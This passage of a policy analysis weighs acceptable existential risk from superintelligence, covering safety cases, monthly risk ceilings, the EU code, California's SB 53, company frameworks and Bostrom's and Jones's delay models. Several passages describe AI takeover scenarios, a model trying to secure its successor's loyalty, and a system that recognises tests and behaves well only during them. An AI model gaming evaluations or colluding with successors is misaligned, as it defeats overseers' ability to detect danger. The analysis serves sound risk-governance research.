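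The signatories describe the required level of safety differently. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to build systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which leaves almost no risk. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, calls the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", and "adequate" could mean almost any level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk should be very low but need not be zero. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks developers can only bring the risk down to an acceptable level, "since there are big costs to not building it". The level he would accept therefore depends partly on what people lose by waiting, which is a cost-benefit judgment.

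The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the condition for lifting the ban. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts "until proven safe". This is a real problem if scientists can learn how to make very capable systems safe only by studying such systems, because the ban would then hold back the evidence needed to lift it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of the Statement as a declaration of values, but legislators eventually had to set a minimum age to put the child labour ban into law.

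MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty, Plan S, to try to put the Statement into practice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requiring approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside a monitored facility. The researchers set the prohibition threshold low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the threshold would allow.

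Scher and colleagues give no comparable measure for ending the halt. It would last as long as it takes to "solve critical alignment challenges", potentially for decades. A council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. Inspectors could detect a hidden cluster of 17 chips, but the council would have no agreed test for deciding whether researchers had solved alignment.

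### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives an assessor something more definite to examine. In one version of pacing, a company must convince outside auditors with a safety case before deploying a model. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it addresses their concerns.

How much evidence the auditors need depends on how much residual risk they will accept. Suppose they initially think a new system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that every safe system passes each of their tests, as do half of all dangerous systems. Each pass halves the odds of danger, which start at 1 to 4. After five passes the odds are 1 to 128, a risk of about 0.8 percent, and getting below 0.1 percent takes eight passes. But this assumes that passing one test doesn't make a dangerous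 system more likely to pass the next. If every dangerous system that passes the first test also passes the rest, the risk stays at 11 percent however many more tests the auditors run.

Westover (2026) objects to the whole approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the AI Futures Project published on 30 November 2026. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. A developer can show that a weak model lacks the ability to do serious harm, but for a stronger model it has to show that the model will not use that ability or that safeguards will stop it. Auditors would therefore have to rely on "unprincipled judgements", which would be confusing and controversial. Because companies would also be under great pressure to continue, Westover expects auditors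 to let dangerous models through, so that companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover adds that even knowing exactly which deployments are dangerous would not be enough. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before reaching the edge, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. And if a company has poor security, thieves could use its discoveries to build a dangerous model that the company would never have released.

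The best argument for safety cases comes partly from the same organisation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had argued in August that the speed of AI progress is an imperfect proxy for danger. A cap on research computing slows a careful company as much as a reckless one, and most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak. Auditors who examine safety cases can slow companies down when the danger is greatest, and they give companies a reason to pay for safer designs and better monitoring. If a company catches a model trying to secure its successor's loyalty, slower research probably helps, but withdrawing the model is more useful.

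Writing the argument down also helps when the judgments in it are shaky, because unwritten judgments are hard for critics to challenge. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment, and lets a company explain how it has applied the more subjective parts of its safety policy.

If nobody can make a compelling case, as Westover assumes, and the company bears the burden of proof, a competent auditor should reject every case, and the pause should last until someone can make a compelling one. The premise alone therefore doesn't lead to dangerous approvals; Westover also predicts that auditors will give way under pressure. This is plausible, and Lifland and colleagues concede that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist such pressure. But the prediction is about institutions, so a regulator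 could reduce the danger by giving auditors secure funding and making rejection the default.

Some judgment seems unavoidable. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland replies that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgment calls. Lifland would still give governments this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks to the public themselves.

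Westover would rather start with rules that are easier to check, such as limiting a company's spending on computing for AI research to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Auditors can measure computing more easily than safety, but Westover doesn't derive the 10 percent from any level of risk. Westover hopes an international ban would follow and last until there is "a science of how to safely build powerful AI". Judging when that science exists would probably require something like a safety case.

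### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

Lifland and colleagues also give an example of a risk ceiling, under which each company would have to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month. Several independent assessors with the same access as an employee would forecast each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their forecasts.

The 1 percent ceiling is based on an estimate of what the United States could achieve by itself, not on a view of how much risk humanity should tolerate. Lifland and colleagues suppose that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this chance to around 40 percent without letting China get ahead. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month. They stress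 that they are highly uncertain about these figures. The ceiling could be lower if China adopted similar rules, and higher if China sped up.

To find the total risk a ceiling permits, add up the hazards:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−companies × monthly hazard × months).

If three companies are always at the ceiling, the cumulative hazard over 18 months is 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is lower than 54 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

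But the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow companies down. Lifland and colleagues think domestic rules could give the United States about an extra year. If the three companies also stay at the ceiling for that year, the total risk grows.

| Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe with three companies at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 42 percent |
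| 30 months | 59 percent |
| 46 months | 75 percent |

After 46 months, total risk is as high as it would have been at full speed with no ceiling. A monthly ceiling therefore limits total risk only if something also limits how long companies operate under it. Total risk also rises with the number of companies, so five companies at the ceiling for 18 months create the same 59 percent risk as three companies do in 30 months.

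A government could instead start with the total it will accept and work back to the ceiling for three companies.

| Total risk allowed | Monthly ceiling per company over 18 months | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.95 percent | 0.57 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.20 percent | 0.12 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.01 percent |

Companies don't have to use their full risk allowance every month. Lifland and colleagues expect the early part of the takeoff period to be less dangerous than the later part, so they would set the monthly maximum somewhat above 1 percent to get an average of 1 percent. That gives companies more room late in the period, when a mistake would be most dangerous. A fixed budget for the whole period would limit the total risk however it was distributed, but companies might use it up before finishing the work, and the regulator would then have to either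 raise the limit or extend the deadline.

It would be very hard to check whether a company had kept to the ceiling. Suppose one assessor puts its monthly risk at 0.1 percent and another at 1.9 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1 percent, which is exactly the ceiling. The total risk over 18 months is about 5 percent if the lower estimate is right for all three companies, and about 64 percent if the higher one is.

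Assessors could not quickly settle the disagreement from experience, because even with all three companies at the ceiling, there would be a 70 percent chance of a year without a catastrophe. They would also have to agree on what they were forecasting. A takeover might happen in steps, from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre to a billion deaths, and governments may no longer be able to intervene by the later steps. Lifland and colleagues note that the outside assessments companies already allow have various shortcomings, and that the example they cite contains no numerical estimate of risk.

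### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, which applies to the most advanced models, recognises in its preamble that the precautionary principle is important for risks that scientists cannot yet assess completely. The preamble concludes only that companies should take account of trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. This adds to the risks a company has to consider but doesn't limit how much risk may remain.

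Under the code, companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. Each company must define risk tiers in terms of what its models can do, decide how to use those tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify the method. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send its reasons to the EU's AI Office. Companies may express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or in numbers. The code's example of a numerical estimate has "X-Y%" in place of a probability.

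Companies also have to include a safety margin. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for models improving after the assessment, tests missing some of their abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. This is sensible guidance about what a margin is for, but companies can't apply it without a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a company estimates a risk of 0.5 percent and thinks the true figure could be ten times higher. It should then treat the risk as 5 percent, which is acceptable if its limit is 10 percent and unacceptable if its limit is 1 percent.

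AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that this approach makes companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, so they have less freedom to change their minds when a release is close. Even if a company chooses its own number, choosing it in advance is better than choosing it the night before a launch, which is when managers made their decision about *Challenger*.

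In September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, California passed a law on advanced AI, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. These figures set a minimum size for the harm but don't limit how probable it may be. Large developers set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they must follow their published policy. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules or lying about them, but the law doesn't require those rules to achieve any particular level of safety.

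The companies' policies mostly rely on capability thresholds as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require stronger safeguards. A capability threshold determines when a company has to act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. If a model without safeguards would bring a 10 percent annual chance of catastrophe, safeguards that stop 90 percent of catastrophes leave a 1 percent annual risk, and those that stop 99 percent leave 0.1 percent. The company can't judge which safeguards are good enough until it decides how much risk it will accept.

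OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states the standard in words. The company will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, and it applies the same standard to "Critical" capabilities during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are required. A critic writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Competition can also change the standard. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

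GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers do, reasoning that the overall risk depends on several developers. The policy now contains Anthropic's own plans and recommendations for what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low".

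The reasoning is partly right. If one of three companies at the 1 percent ceiling stopped and the other two carried on unchanged, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months would fall from 42 to 30 percent. One company cannot make the world safe by stopping, but a 12-point reduction in risk is very large by the standards of any other industry. The benefit would be smaller if the company's rivals sped up in response, or if the company lost the chance to improve their practices.

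Since making the change, Anthropic has begun publishing reports on how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. Since April 2026 it has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. These steps improve the checking, but reviewers still need a standard to check against, and Amodei's aim of very small risks includes no number.

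### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. Lifland and colleagues compare their ceiling with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an AI catastrophe could kill everyone instead of one aircraft's passengers. Lifland and colleagues call their ceiling "enormously high" but think even that might be extremely difficult to meet.

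Scher and colleagues use a similar comparison to reject a 10 percent chance of extinction. They write that governments routinely demand stringent precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong argument against accepting 10 percent. But governments license reactors once the operators take those precautions, and Scher and colleagues don't specify what chance of extinction would be low enough to license a superintelligence.

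American nuclear regulators did give reasons for their number, which they based on the dangers people already live with and the alternatives to nuclear power. In a 1986 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. It also wanted the risks of nuclear power to be no greater than those of other practical ways to generate electricity.

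The same reasoning can produce a number for AI. Carlsmith puts the chance that other causes will destroy civilisation at 0.1 percent a year, and 0.1 percent of that is 1 in a million a year. Three companies at the 1 percent ceiling would create a risk of about 30 percent in a year, which is 300,000 times as high.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail. AI assessors have no comparable record, so a company that promised a risk of 1 in a million today could not show that it had kept the promise. According to MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, AI companies' safety frameworks fall short, on several points, of the minimum that established industries expect when they manage risk.

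It is also harder to say what people would use instead of superintelligence. Several signatories of the Statement, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, think controllable AI tools could provide the benefits far more safely. If they are right, superintelligence would add little benefit to justify its risk, and the nuclear commission's reasoning would support a very strict limit on that risk. People who believe that only superintelligence could cure most diseases soon, or protect humanity from other disasters, would accept a higher limit.

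## Models that weigh delay against lives and benefits

How much risk people should accept from superintelligence depends partly on how it would benefit them, and a few philosophers and economists have weighed the risk and the benefits in a single calculation. The most detailed attempt is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom measures both in years of life for people alive today. The calculation gives a delay to the nearest month once every input has a number, so it is a useful example of what must be specified to arrive at a particular length of delay.

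### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average if it is never launched. He supposes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, average life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent.

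The limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades. Bostrom therefore prefers to compare the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he thinks people are wrong to compare AI development to Russian roulette.

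The 97 percent risk limit doesn't show when a delay should end. At a risk just under that limit, launching now is barely better than never launching, and it may be far worse than launching in ten years. Similarly, a patient who would choose surgery over no surgery may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

### The stopping rule

To find the best date, Bostrom gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance in each year after it. Call these death rates m₀ and m₁. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls as safety work proceeds. If the work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate of safety progress is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p = p₀e^(−rt). Someone alive today can then expect to live, in years,

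(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) ÷ m₁.

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1/m₁ years that follow.

Suppose the people still alive at some point consider waiting one more year. Safety work during that year takes about r × p off the risk. But each person has a chance m₀ of dying in the meantime and missing the launch, which is a loss only if the launch would have gone well. They also get to live the year itself, which is worth m₁ of a life after the launch, or one year in 1,400. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

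r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

Rearranging this gives the stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

In his appendix, Bostrom gets the same result by setting the derivative of expected life-years to zero. He writes it as a date, (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)], the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to p*. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the rule gives these delays.

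| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.7 years |

In the first row the starting risk is below 69 percent, so the best choice is to launch at once. The delays match those Bostrom published, except for what seems to be a misprint in his table. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but his table has 14.3, the same as for a starting risk of 80 percent.

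Steel's procedure needed somebody to supply a safety target, but here the acceptable risk is calculated, and it doesn't depend on the starting risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who thinks the risk today is 99 percent should wait 15.9 years and someone who thinks it is 50 percent should wait 9.4, but both should launch when their estimate falls to 19 percent. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now could therefore agree on how low the risk must be before launch, as long as they agree about the rate of progress.

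Bostrom's rule conflicts with precaution most sharply when progress is slow. If safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, reducing the risk to a fixed target of 1 percent would take 389 years, while his rule would allow a launch at a risk of 50 percent. Nearly everyone whose interests he counts would be dead long before the work was finished, so for them slow progress is a reason to accept more risk.

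Bostrom's optimal delays are probably too short because he assumes too high a death rate. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but among 8 billion people it means 200 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today are young enough to have decades left, and only those who die during a short delay lose their lives to it. With Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 5.7 years if the risk halves each year, by which time it has fallen to 1 percent. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 20 years, with a launch at 6 percent risk, though this is somewhat too long because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Some delay would be worthwhile even if the risk fell by only 1 percent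 each year.

A government that repeated the calculation every year would not keep moving the date, because the risk falls while p* stays the same. But people may not follow the plan. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, they may think "not today", and then think the same on the next date.

### How value judgments change the delay

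The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. Bostrom then adds other value judgments one at a time. The table shows the best delay from a starting risk of 50 percent, for three rates of safety progress.

| Value judgments | 1 percent a year | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
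| Later years count less, by 3 percent a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same again, and extra years have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the optimal delay because it reduces the gain from a successful launch. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth about 33 years, and the 40 expected without one are worth about 18. The launch therefore multiplies the value of a person's future by 1.8 instead of 35. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good restores part of the gain. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting shortens the delay, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

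Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should not launch at a risk above 7 percent, because waiting a year would greatly improve their chance of reaching that life. This assumes the same discount rate and that the risk halves each year.

In the last row, each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, so a life ten times as long is worth only about 5.5 times as much. Bostrom measures this effect with a coefficient of risk aversion, which he sets at 0.26 in the table based on studies of how people trade length of life against risk. In the case with 1 percent progress, the delay is about a year with a coefficient of 0.15 and 7.1 years with 0.35. Another standard formula for diminishing value, which he adjusts to give similar risk aversion, leads to an immediate launch. He prefers the first formula because it usually fits the data better.

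People's interests in the launch date also conflict. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and all years count equally, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

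Bostrom considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy and that further years add little. This view would delay the launch considerably and give more weight to the young, who have most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom rejects it as a reaction to the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the thirtieth.

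### Pausing once the system exists

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model accounts for both. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a system is ready to launch, progress speeds up because they can study the system itself and use its help, then slows as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

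If the risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 26 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it starts at 80 percent, it is 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed phases does. Bostrom works through eight scenarios with seven starting risks each, and 32 of the 44 pauses he finds end exactly when a phase does. It makes sense to stop waiting when progress suddenly slows, but this means his conclusion that the best pause is often "months or a small number of years" largely restates a guess about how long the fast progress will last.

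Bostrom summarises the lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly to the point where they could launch the system, then pause there. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching today is 50 percent, and the system would normally be ready in 20 years, with safety work removing 5 percent of the risk each year until then. If the system could be ready immediately, the best plan in the model would be to get it ready now and launch it 1.3 years later. The risk of extinction would be 26 percent, compared with about 10 percent under the best pause on the normal schedule, but the model favours the earlier launch because it avoids nearly two decades of ordinary deaths.

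Grace, who wants a pause as soon as possible, doubts that anyone can stop at precisely the right moment, whereas the decision-maker in Bostrom's model always can. If there is a good chance that developers will fail to stop once the system is ready, the fast progress of the later phase is worth much less, and the case for hurrying towards it is much weaker.

The best pause also depends on the death rate before the launch. If other medical advances cut that rate to 1 in 1,400, the pause for the 50 percent case in the first scenario grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it is 14.9 years. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall around that time, because AI systems just short of superintelligence could help people make weapons sooner than they could get new drugs through clinical trials.

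### A policy instead of a date

Even the multiphase model assumes that everyone knows the risk. Bostrom's last model drops this assumption. The risk when the system is ready is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

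In the scenario above, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A pass lowers that average to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64 percent. After each result the decision-maker chooses again between launching and waiting, so the solution is a policy that specifies what to do after every possible series of results. Under the best policy, the expected wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

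Tests can lengthen or shorten the delay. In this scenario they raise the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a second scenario, where safety work goes twice as fast in the third phase after the system is ready, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People now alive are better off in both cases because they spend less time waiting for systems that are probably safe.

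Such a policy is more useful than a fixed launch date, and it has the same form as the European Commission's rule that a measure should last until the evidence is adequate and the risk acceptable. Bostrom's version adds a way to decide how much evidence is worth waiting for, but it depends on accurate test results. A system that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass even if it were dangerous, and each pass would wrongly bring the launch closer.

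### How much risk economic growth is worth

AI could raise incomes as well as lengthen lives. The economist Charles Jones starts with income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use, and asks how long people should run it.

Jones answers by comparing two ratios. The first is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. The second is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, so the second ratio is roughly six for the average American. It rises as people get richer, because further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should run the AI until the second ratio reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly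 extra consumption loses its value. Jones also measures this with a coefficient of risk aversion, applied here to consumption instead of years of life.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Growth in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the growth rate is five times the risk. That is already below six, so people should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

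In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting it is better than never having it. With risk aversion of 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the cutoff would rise only to 7.1 percent. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because people care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

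Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these cutoffs compare adopting AI with never having it. A government that waited until the risk fell to 4.9 percent and then went ahead would do no better, by Jones's measure, than one that banned AI permanently. It would have to wait longer to gain anything from AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk, but he doesn't model the delay. Tom Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), includes pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results and that pauses are worthwhile in some cases in the corrected version.

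In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones observes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. Spread over twenty years, that value could justify spending 5 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year is justified even if one gives no weight to future generations.

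This much caution is compatible with accepting a 29 percent risk, because spending can reduce the risk without delaying the benefits. If extra spending raised safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model, starting from a 50 percent risk, would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 3 percent.

### Counting future generations

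For someone who cares mainly about humanity's future, the cost of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. In a model that Bostrom summarises, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch and finds the best date where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If safety here means the chance of surviving the launch, and h is the yearly background risk, the condition is

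r × p ÷ (1 − p) = h, or p* = h ÷ (h + r).

This is Bostrom's stopping rule with h in place of m₀ and no danger left after launch. With Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 8.4 years if the remaining risk falls by half each year, 38 years if it falls by a tenth, and 170 years if it falls by a hundredth. In the last case, the best choice under Bostrom's rule for people now alive was to launch at once.

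Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays can in theory be justified if future generations count. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point could be worth at most ten million years of delay, though safety work might take far less time. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and faced no danger except AI. If the risk from AI started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth of its remaining level each year, the best delay would be about 169 years, by which time the risk would be around 1 in 100 million.

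Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the highest risk that people should accept. When Jones discounts the future less in the case of unlimited wealth, this cutoff falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. The comparison is again with never having AI. If people can wait, later generations still get the longer lives and are more likely to exist.

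Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object mainly that it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially striking because Bostrom is known for emphasising the far future. He also doubts that living people want what the model maximises. He writes that the average person would probably not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks launching superintelligence would need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

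The 95 percent figure is slightly unfair, because in the simple timing model an immediate launch at that risk is best only if waiting would hardly help, with safety work removing no more than about 0.05 percent of the risk each year. But the point about preferences applies at lower risks too. In a comment on the online version of the paper, Jan Kulveit adds that the calculation ignores people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

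In the same discussion, Bostrom replies that the view he analyses is not his overall view. He thinks it is worth studying separately as one part of a more complicated ethics. People's concern for their children favours a later launch, but their concern for their parents favours an earlier one. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he has set aside and may never write. On consent, he compares his analysis to working out the odds of surgery, which a patient may want done even though the decision is the patient's.

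Another commenter objects that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for even a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments in practice come much closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. The commenter replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

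That last reply is persuasive, because even a little concern for the future changes the answer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. At the best delay of 9.4 years, people now alive can expect to live about 910 years. A delay of either 5 or 15 years gives them about 875, so the model would give no reason to choose between these two delays. But the risk of extinction is 30 percent after 5 years and 10 percent after 15, so anyone who gives even the slightest weight to future generations should choose the longer one.

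The models also treat a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 20 percent of people, since either way each person has a 20 percent chance of dying. Jones notes that many people instinctively distinguish the two, and that a model that did so might have lower cutoffs.

### Whether the models answer the indeterminacy critique

Turner and Hartzell found that the precautionary principle does not determine how much precaution to take. Bostrom's calculation does, and it even derives the acceptable risk, so someone who starts from a possible catastrophe can work out how long to delay. But he does not use a precautionary principle, and without one, delay is not always the best choice. Sometimes it is better to launch at once or to speed up. His results therefore support the critique of the principle, but they also show that the length of a delay need not be arbitrary.

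Precaution could enter the calculation as risk aversion. In the case with 1 percent progress and all three of Bostrom's value judgments, raising the risk-aversion coefficient from 0.15 to 0.35 lengthens the delay from one year to seven. But the precautionary principle doesn't determine the coefficient. Bostrom took his from data on people's choices about their own lives, and governments may have reason to be more careful with everyone's lives than individuals are with their own.

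Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, because a real pause might, for example, push research into secret or military projects. He finds a pause most attractive when a leading developer gives up some of its own lead, since such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. Its length depends on the size of the lead, which he puts at a few months, rather than on his calculations of the best delay.

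How much the value judgments matter depends on the rate of safety progress. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is between 3.2 and 3.9 years under every set of values in Bostrom's table, and 8.4 years for someone who counts only humanity's survival. A government could choose a delay of three to nine years without resolving the moral disagreements. If safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay ranges from zero to 170 years under the same values.

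## Models that promise a limit on risk when the value of safety research is unknown

A regulator who doesn't know the rate of safety progress could apply maximin to that rate, instead of to the chance that AI is lethal, and plan for the slowest progress. In the earlier example, this meant waiting 28 years to be sure of a 1 percent risk even if safety work removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A worst-case rule can therefore set a definite delay without anyone putting a value on what people lose by waiting. But the 28-year figure depends on assuming that the rate cannot be lower than a tenth.

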